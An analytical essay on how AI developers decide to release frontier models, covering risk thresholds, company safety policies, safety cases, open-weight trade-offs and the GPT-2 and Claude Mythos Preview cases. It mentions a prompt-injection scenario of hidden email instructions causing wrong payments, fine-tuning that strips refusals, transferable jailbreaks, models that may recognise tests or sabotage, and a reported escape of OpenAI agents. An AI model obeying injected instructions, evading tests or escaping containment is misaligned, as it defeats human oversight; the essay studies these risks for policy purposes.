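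Risks do not always accumulate in this way. If Norrland withdraws Heron when it launches Heron 2, the second release may add nothing to the total risk. Defenders may also use the new models to fix the weaknesses that criminals exploit. Both are reasons to measure the total again after each release instead of adding up old estimates.

A fixed baseline does not solve a related problem that arises when companies release models at the same time. Suppose Norrland and a rival have equally capable models ready. Either model alone would raise the yearly risk from 2.0% to 4.0%, but both together would raise it only to 4.2%, because criminals need just one of them. Each company expects the other to go ahead, and calculates that its own release adds 0.2 points. Both calculations are correct and both releases pass, yet the risk rises by 2.2 points. Somebody would have to assess the two releases jointly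 to catch the problem.

### From the Seoul commitments to company rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would keep risks within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a fixed limit on the remaining risk, with no exception for competition, but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds.

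Several companies already had such policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published examples, all of which aim to keep risks "at an acceptable level". The companies mostly define that level with capability thresholds rather than probabilities, because testers can measure a model's abilities more easily than the chance of a disaster. The basic rule is that a company whose model reaches a certain ability must have certain safeguards before it takes the next step.

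OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means roughly the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this requirement as stronger than before. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

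Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The old rule scored the risk after safeguards, so the two versions differ less than their wording suggests. Still, the old rule set a maximum risk level, whereas the new one leaves people inside OpenAI to decide what counts as sufficient. The change divided outside experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again.

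Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, sets thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, for novel types, for automated research, and for misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their developer did not intend) in positions where they could commit sabotage. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter in places. For novel weapons, for example, they probably include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights.

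Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also identifies ability levels at which models need additional safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The review rates the update as an improvement overall.

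The three companies divide the final approval differently:

| Company | Who examines the evidence | Who approves | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, which makes a recommendation | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses | A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report and collect comments on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision; both must approve it if marginal risk was a major argument |
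| Google | Internal safety and responsibility teams | An "appropriate" corporate governance body, in the wording of the February 2025 version | No named outside body |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a section on governance, but the outside review finds it thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. None of these frameworks requires anyone outside the company's own structure to agree before a release.

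### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A release rule based on a threshold works only if people can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how difficult this can be. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress brings 3 times as much computing power and 3 times the efficiency, so models improve by a factor of 9. At double the pace, they would make two years of ordinary progress in one year and improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since research can run into other limits.

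In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the equivalent threshold in its earlier policy, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In July it revised the threshold to exclude cases in which AI tools only keep progress steady while other factors slow it down. The change is arguably reasonable, because Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and steady progress may stay steady. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will invite suspicion, whatever its reasons.

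METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as of mid-July, with access to confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, gave an uncertain judgment that that model had not met the threshold, which Zinner points out is compatible with the filing.

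Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy requires measures such as keeping comprehensive logs of critical development work and testing its safeguards more thoroughly. The policy does not automatically require a halt, and whether Anthropic also has to delay a model depends partly on its competitors.

### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. According to The Decoder's article on the 2025 update, the adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI must also confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent an immediate race to the bottom but still allow a gradual decline in which each company stays slightly safer than the least careful one.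 Google's February 2025 framework included a looser statement that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's clauses drew more criticism because its original promise had been so firm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations.

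Anthropic must delay if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic must match or exceed their protection. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is also when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

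Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example of simultaneous releases, if Norrland holds back and its rival does not, the yearly risk is 4.0% instead of 4.2%. Norrland might lose most of its influence for that small reduction. Anthropic acknowledges that no such situation has arisen yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

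Anthropic has limited its use of this reasoning. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the company must explain in its Risk Report how competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed in a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. That freedom has some value, but it is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

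The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3 for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were very costly, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Past sacrifices are some evidence of good character, but they are not a substitute for a commitment about future decisions.

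A deeper objection to Anthropic's argument is that it treats competitors' behaviour as fixed. A public promise to stop could make it easier for rivals to stop too and give governments an example to build on, but not if the promise lapses when competition becomes fierce. The strength of this objection depends on whether rivals would respond. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what its *People must remain in control of the future* calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. This shows that a leading developer can stop for a while on its own, but a short pause is weak evidence about how long it could sustain one. OpenAI itself concluded that the industry needs shared standards.

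### What a safety case adds to a list of tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice long before AI companies took it up. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must show why its installation is safe enough, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

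A list of tests contains results. A safety case also states what those results are supposed to prove, and what else has to be true. Suppose Norrland and Brask want to show that hidden text will cause no more than one wrong payment every ten years. They might argue as follows:

- Brask's customers receive about 2,000 emails with hidden instructions each year.
- A filter stops 95% of them, which leaves 100.
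- Heron obeys 0.4% of those, or 0.4 a year on average.
- A person checks every payment and catches nine out of ten wrong ones, which leaves 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

The expected rate of wrong payments is within the limit, but if Brask removes the human check, it rises to one every two and a half years. Heron's test results would stay the same, so a list of tests would not reveal the problem, but the safety case would show which claim no longer holds.

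The 0.4% may also be too low, because it comes from tests on ordinary attacks and the emails that get past the filter may be unusually clever. If Heron obeys 10% of those emails, ten wrong payments a year will reach the human checker, who will miss about one. A reviewer would therefore ask Norrland to test Heron on emails that the filter fails to stop.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It supports its overall assessment of the risk from misaligned models with eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four kinds of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the actual training, and tests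 of the finished models. Readers who distrust the tests, perhaps because the models may recognise when they are being tested, can see how much of the argument would survive without that evidence. Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which would be an unstated assumption in a list of tests.

Safety cases can also become an empty exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that wants to release a product is similarly tempted to start by assuming that the product is safe. Independent reviewers can help if they look for the weakest claim in the safety case and the developer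 has to respond to what they find.

A safety case does not supply a standard either. "Acceptably safe" could refer to a fixed limit, a small marginal risk or a favourable balance of benefits, and the developer has to specify which. Anthropic found the lists of controls in earlier versions of its policy too rigid and now prefers arguments of this kind. However, outsiders can verify a list more easily, and Anthropic itself warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

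### Moving the decision ahead of release

Safety cases traditionally support a decision to put something into use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring them before its frontier training runs could continue, which would bring the decision forward to before any customer has seen the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

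The escape of OpenAI's agents in July explains much of the change, because a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the escape. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already announced in August work on stronger safeguards at all stages of training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a new monitoring system had become mandatory for the most capable training runs, although it required roughly 20% more computing power.

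During training, the argument for safety has to depend mostly on containment, because a developer cannot yet rely on a half-trained model to behave well. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system. Deciding early lets the developer stop before customers depend on the model. But the model keeps changing, so an argument that was convincing in the third week may be out of date by the tenth. A useful rule would specify which new abilities or incidents require the developer to make the case again.

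OpenAI's internal bodies still judge these reviews. On 30 November, both OpenAI and Amodei proposed standards that would bind more than one company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants developers to assess the risks before they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and wants regulators to have the power to block either step. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity early and often, so it suits decisions made during training. But it is a less direct guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well may differ in how readily they deceive people or break into computers. OpenAI therefore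 wants other evaluations alongside it, and proposes that the first threshold focus on how reliably people can monitor the model.

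## What changes when the weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control the copies people download, so it has to settle questions before release that it could have put off if it had hosted the model.

### Copies the developer cannot reach

Suppose Norrland publishes Heron's weights in September and finds in October a way to stop Heron from obeying hidden instructions. Brask uses the hosted version, so Norrland can repair Brask's assistant overnight. A rival bookkeeping service that downloaded Heron stays vulnerable until its engineers hear of the new version, check that it works with their software, and install it. Norrland could delete the old files from its website, but the rival's copy would keep working.

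Users of ordinary open-source software often fail to install updates. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expect AI models to have an additional problem, because a safety update often makes a model refuse things it used to do, whereas a software update usually makes a program work better. Anyone who wants the lost abilities has a reason to keep the old version.

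*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework in November.

The only safeguards that remain are the ones trained into the weights, and further training can remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. A company can also unknowingly weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data of its own. Most users lack the skill to remove safeguards from a large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can do it and share the altered model with everyone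 else.

Several duties in ordinary release guidance therefore lose much of their force:

| Duty | If Norrland hosts Heron | If Norrland has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Warn operators about a threat found after release | It writes to every customer | It posts a notice, without knowing who holds copies |
| Repair a flaw | It changes the model for everyone | It offers a new version that people can ignore |
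| Watch for misuse | It reads its logs | It looks for indirect signs, such as altered copies on public websites |
| Stop a malicious user | It closes the account | It can invoke the licence, if it can identify the user |
| Undo a release that went wrong | It switches back to the older model | It cannot |
| Test before release | It tests the system that customers will use | It also has to test what others could turn the model into |

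Operators keep their own duties. The rival bookkeeping service can still log what its copy of Heron does and have a person confirm each payment. But a fraudster who runs Heron at home has no operator overseeing his use.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights see some of this loss of control as a benefit. A developer that cannot withdraw a model also cannot change it without notice or cut off a customer. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to less common languages and specialised work that large developers may neglect.

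Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against the model itself without asking for permission. Some safety research depends on this access, particularly interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that researchers know how shallow a model's trained refusals are only because they could study open models. It also gives examples of defenders who benefited from retraining a model. The team that won the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had retrained one to find and fix software flaws.

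Another argument for publishing weights is that it limits the power of a few companies. If only a few companies can train and run strong models, everyone else depends on their decisions about prices, permitted uses and values. Open models make it easier for newcomers to compete. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the last phase of training its own first model.

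Governments may have similar worries about depending on another country's models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs" in an essay accompanying Meta's August launch. Companies that publish weights can benefit commercially, because outsiders improve the models for free and the companies can use those improvements in their own products. Their arguments may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine them closely.

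### The case for holding back the most capable models

Seger and colleagues accept that open release had done substantially more good than harm up to 2023. They argue that some later models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They reason that highly capable models could help people cause extreme harm, that publication would help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways.

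The first premise has become more plausible since 2023, when, according to the paper, models had arguably not reached the most dangerous levels. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The second premise conflicts with experience in software, where publishing the code often helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues explain the difference with factors that the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed. These include whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on a defence, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads. Attackers can often find software flaws without help, and a patch usually fixes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI developers, by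 contrast, often don't understand why a model misbehaves, their fixes are partial, and nobody can make users install them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increasingly favour attackers, and Seger and colleagues also present this conclusion as tentative.

A supporter of openness could reply that the system under attack often needs repair, rather than the model. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the flaw is in the bank's software, and the bank could use the same model to find it first. This is a good reply for cybersecurity, although criminals need only one serious flaw that the bank has missed. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population from a new disease the way an automatic update protects software. Thinking Machines, which favours openness, considers the net effect on security uncertain.

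For the third premise, Seger and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers deep access through special interfaces, releasing models in stages, and paying members of the public who report failures. OpenAI tried paying for reports on ChatGPT and received more than 1,500, but said they contained few problems its own testers had not already found.

Supporters of openness object that researchers would still need permission from the company they want to examine. Seger and colleagues concede that a developer could choose a friendly auditor, so they recommend that governments consider mandatory audits. They also note that many academics lack the computers to run the largest models. If an independent body controlled access, researchers could do much of the scrutiny that open weights allow, but a hospital using the model would still depend on its supplier more than it would with open weights.

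The two sides draw opposite lessons from the same experiment. In 2023, researchers used open models to generate jailbreaks that also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues consider this a danger because publishing one model exposed weaknesses in others. Thinking Machines counts the experiment among the discoveries that open weights made possible. Both readings are fair, since the closed models already had the weakness and both their developers and attackers could learn of it from the experiment.

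None of the arguments for restriction apply to a small translation model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to publishing weights instead of a single rule for all models.

### Two leaks

A developer can limit access to a model only as long as the weights stay secure. When the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, Stability AI mainly lost control of the timing, because it intended to publish them anyway.

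In 2023, Meta decided to share the weights of its language model LLaMA only with researchers it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked a week later and became available to anyone on the internet. They expect such leaks to be frequent, because the files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people can copy them without leaving a trace.

If a model's weights leak, the developer faces all the difficulties of an open-weight release without having prepared for one. A company that hosts a very capable model therefore has a reason to find out what a thief could do with the weights, even if it has no plans to publish them.

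### Testing for a hostile user

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what a determined attacker could make the model do. Wallace and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting how often an open model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker can use a modified version that doesn't refuse.

OpenAI researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. After removing its refusals, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

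The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open models. In separate tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

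The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The specially trained model tended to fail for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one attacking somebody else's network would find them hard to hide.

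Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. They write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has limits. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what those could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the specialist training data was fairly small and the tools were simple, which could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The weights will also still be available when people invent better training methods, which no test in 2025 could include.

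The conclusion does not carry over to newer models either. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. The open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores about 152 on that index and o3 about 147, although their margins of error overlap. A developer publishing a model that strong could not reassure the public by pointing out that gpt-oss stayed below o3.

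### What Thinking Machines published about Inkling

Thinking Machines released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing, and published them later that month.

Thinking Machines tested both models for dangerous knowledge, misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines then trained versions that complied with harmful requests and ran its tests of dangerous abilities on them. It found these versions comparable to existing open models and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

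The tests are wide-ranging and cover dangers that Wallace and colleagues did not examine. But the retraining that Thinking Machines describes only removed refusals, while OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The post also summarises the results without giving scores, so readers cannot tell how close Inkling came to other models or how uncertain the comparison was. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs".

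The decision depended heavily on marginal risk. Thinking Machines argued that models at least as strong in these areas could already be downloaded. It acknowledges that this reasoning will have to change as its models approach the frontier, and that it has not yet worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to a more open stage or what should stop it.

### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues propose rules for releasing open models whose abilities approach the frontier, sorting releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after likely modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are published,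 society can rely only on its other defences.

To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework recommends judging these four factors together and gives no separate test for any of them. Two developers could therefore place the same model differently, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

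The recommendations for each stage of development vary in how much evidence supports them:

| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Before training, filter dangerous material out of the data | Several experiments in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining better; users can still supply the missing information |
| During development, train the model to resist tampering | Promising research, but experimenters have broken leading methods with little effort |
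| Before release, test deliberately altered versions and give auditors full access | Experiments showing that ordinary tests miss abilities that retraining brings out |
| Set danger thresholds lower than for hosted models | A sound argument from the loss of control, but no measurement of how much lower |
| Release in stages | Mainly argument, and the example of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 |
| After release, trace copies and have hosting platforms check users | Some working techniques, which people can defeat; little evidence that they reduce harm |

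The evidence for filtering is encouraging but mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with one trained on the full amount. Halving some of the data is a milder measure than removing the most dangerous documents, so the finding does not refute the other experiments. It suggests that a developer should measure what its filter achieved rather than assume it worked.

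The case for staged release is harder to assess because Z.AI helped write the framework and is also the source for its main example. In August 2026 the company announced that it would first have vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widen hosted access, and publish the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations. The sequence was sensible, but the framework contains no evidence that the staging prevented any harm.

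Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the capability of the best closed models. This saves small developers work, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would need an outside audit this year could qualify for lighter checks two years later without having become any less dangerous. The framework partly guards against this with fixed "red lines" and periodic reviews of how risk has built up across releases.

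### What a delay of four months is worth

Withholding the weights achieves less if a comparable open model will soon appear anyway. On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than the strongest open model available that day. The average difference in ability was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

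The true lag may be longer. The estimate rises to six months if the open model has to beat the older closed model's score rather than match it. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Closed developers may also have stronger models they have not released. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the real gap may be almost twice what public benchmarks show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

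For a developer well behind the frontier, these figures support publishing, because people can already download something similar. A developer at the frontier would be releasing something people can't yet download. If the four-month lag held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model of similar general ability would appear around January 2027. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights at release, people could have downloaded a model of that ability immediately.

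The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose Heron were the most capable model in the world, criminals could use it for a new kind of fraud, and an open equivalent would follow in four months. If banks needed three months to build a defence, withholding the weights would let them finish in time. If they needed a year, withholding the weights would reduce customers' exposure from twelve months to eight. Both cases assume that the banks know about the danger and start work at once. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare.

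Epoch's average also covers general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. An open developer that successfully filters its biology data might stay behind in that field for years. Hacking ability may be harder to hold back, because it draws on the same programming skills that customers want. Withholding weights therefore delays the spread of dangerous skills by an uncertain amount of time, which fits Seger and colleagues' recommendation to hold some models back at first and reconsider as defences improve.

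## How have developers decided in practice?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, on much stronger evidence. Within the next six months, Anthropic released a similar model behind filters and then withdrew it under a government order, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to launch. The cases are easiest to compare by asking, for each one, what the developer found, who got access and with which safeguards, who outside the company checked, what the developer published, and what happened next.

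### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published the smallest of four versions with a technical paper, and held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security, where researchers had been arguing about it for years.

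OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 contained little evidence of danger. The model usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit it succeeded only about half the time. OpenAI presented no test of whether readers believed the text or whether a propagandist would gain from it. The company admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model, and that other researchers could build an equivalent. It hoped to limit the number of organisations that did so at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

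Many researchers objected to the decision, for different reasons. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it an irresponsible publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, said it would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups from rebuilding the model. The Next Web reported that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that perhaps people should stop having babies, since every new human can also spread fake news. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence.

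The most developed case for publication was Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, whereas a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop is now sold everywhere and does comparatively little damage. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a publication date.

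His argument is stronger for forgeries that people have time to doubt than for spam, where the sender needs only a few careless readers among millions. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) gave reasons for publishing the model, without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

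OpenAI published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model in November. It explained in May that the second version was riskier than the first, but that many groups could already train something similar. Meanwhile, it gave the larger models to outside researchers. A team at Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas examined how well software could detect the model's writing.

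By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some groups building similar models, including Hugging Face, had also chosen to stage their releases. In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI took these results as a reason for more caution in general, but still published the third version, alongside a technical report by Solaiman and colleagues.

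The final report in November contained both worrying and reassuring results. The Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on alone. Suppose a social network ran such a detector on a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts. It would catch 9,500 GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 posts written by people. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

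OpenAI also justified releasing the full model on the grounds that it added little to the third version, released in August. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the third version's 6.72. But the second version had scored 6.07, so most of the increase came with the August release. This is a small example of the problem with marginal risk, since each release made the next one look like a smaller step.

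It is hard to say whether the staging worked. The absence of known misuse might mean that the model was harmless, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that OpenAI could not see what people were doing with the weights. Other groups had released larger models by November, so holding back the final version would have achieved little. OpenAI said it finished the sequence partly to give others a complete example of a staged release. The example was useful in one respect, because outsiders could read and dispute the reasons and results at each stage.

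### Claude Mythos Preview

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He thinks OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 was reasonable at the time, although the model proved harmless, and that Anthropic was worried about a much more specific danger. He overlooks models such as Gopher, which DeepMind described publicly but did not release, but his contrast between the evidence behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions is fair.

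Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it did from 24 February 2026. Over the following weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

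On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms, they could use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

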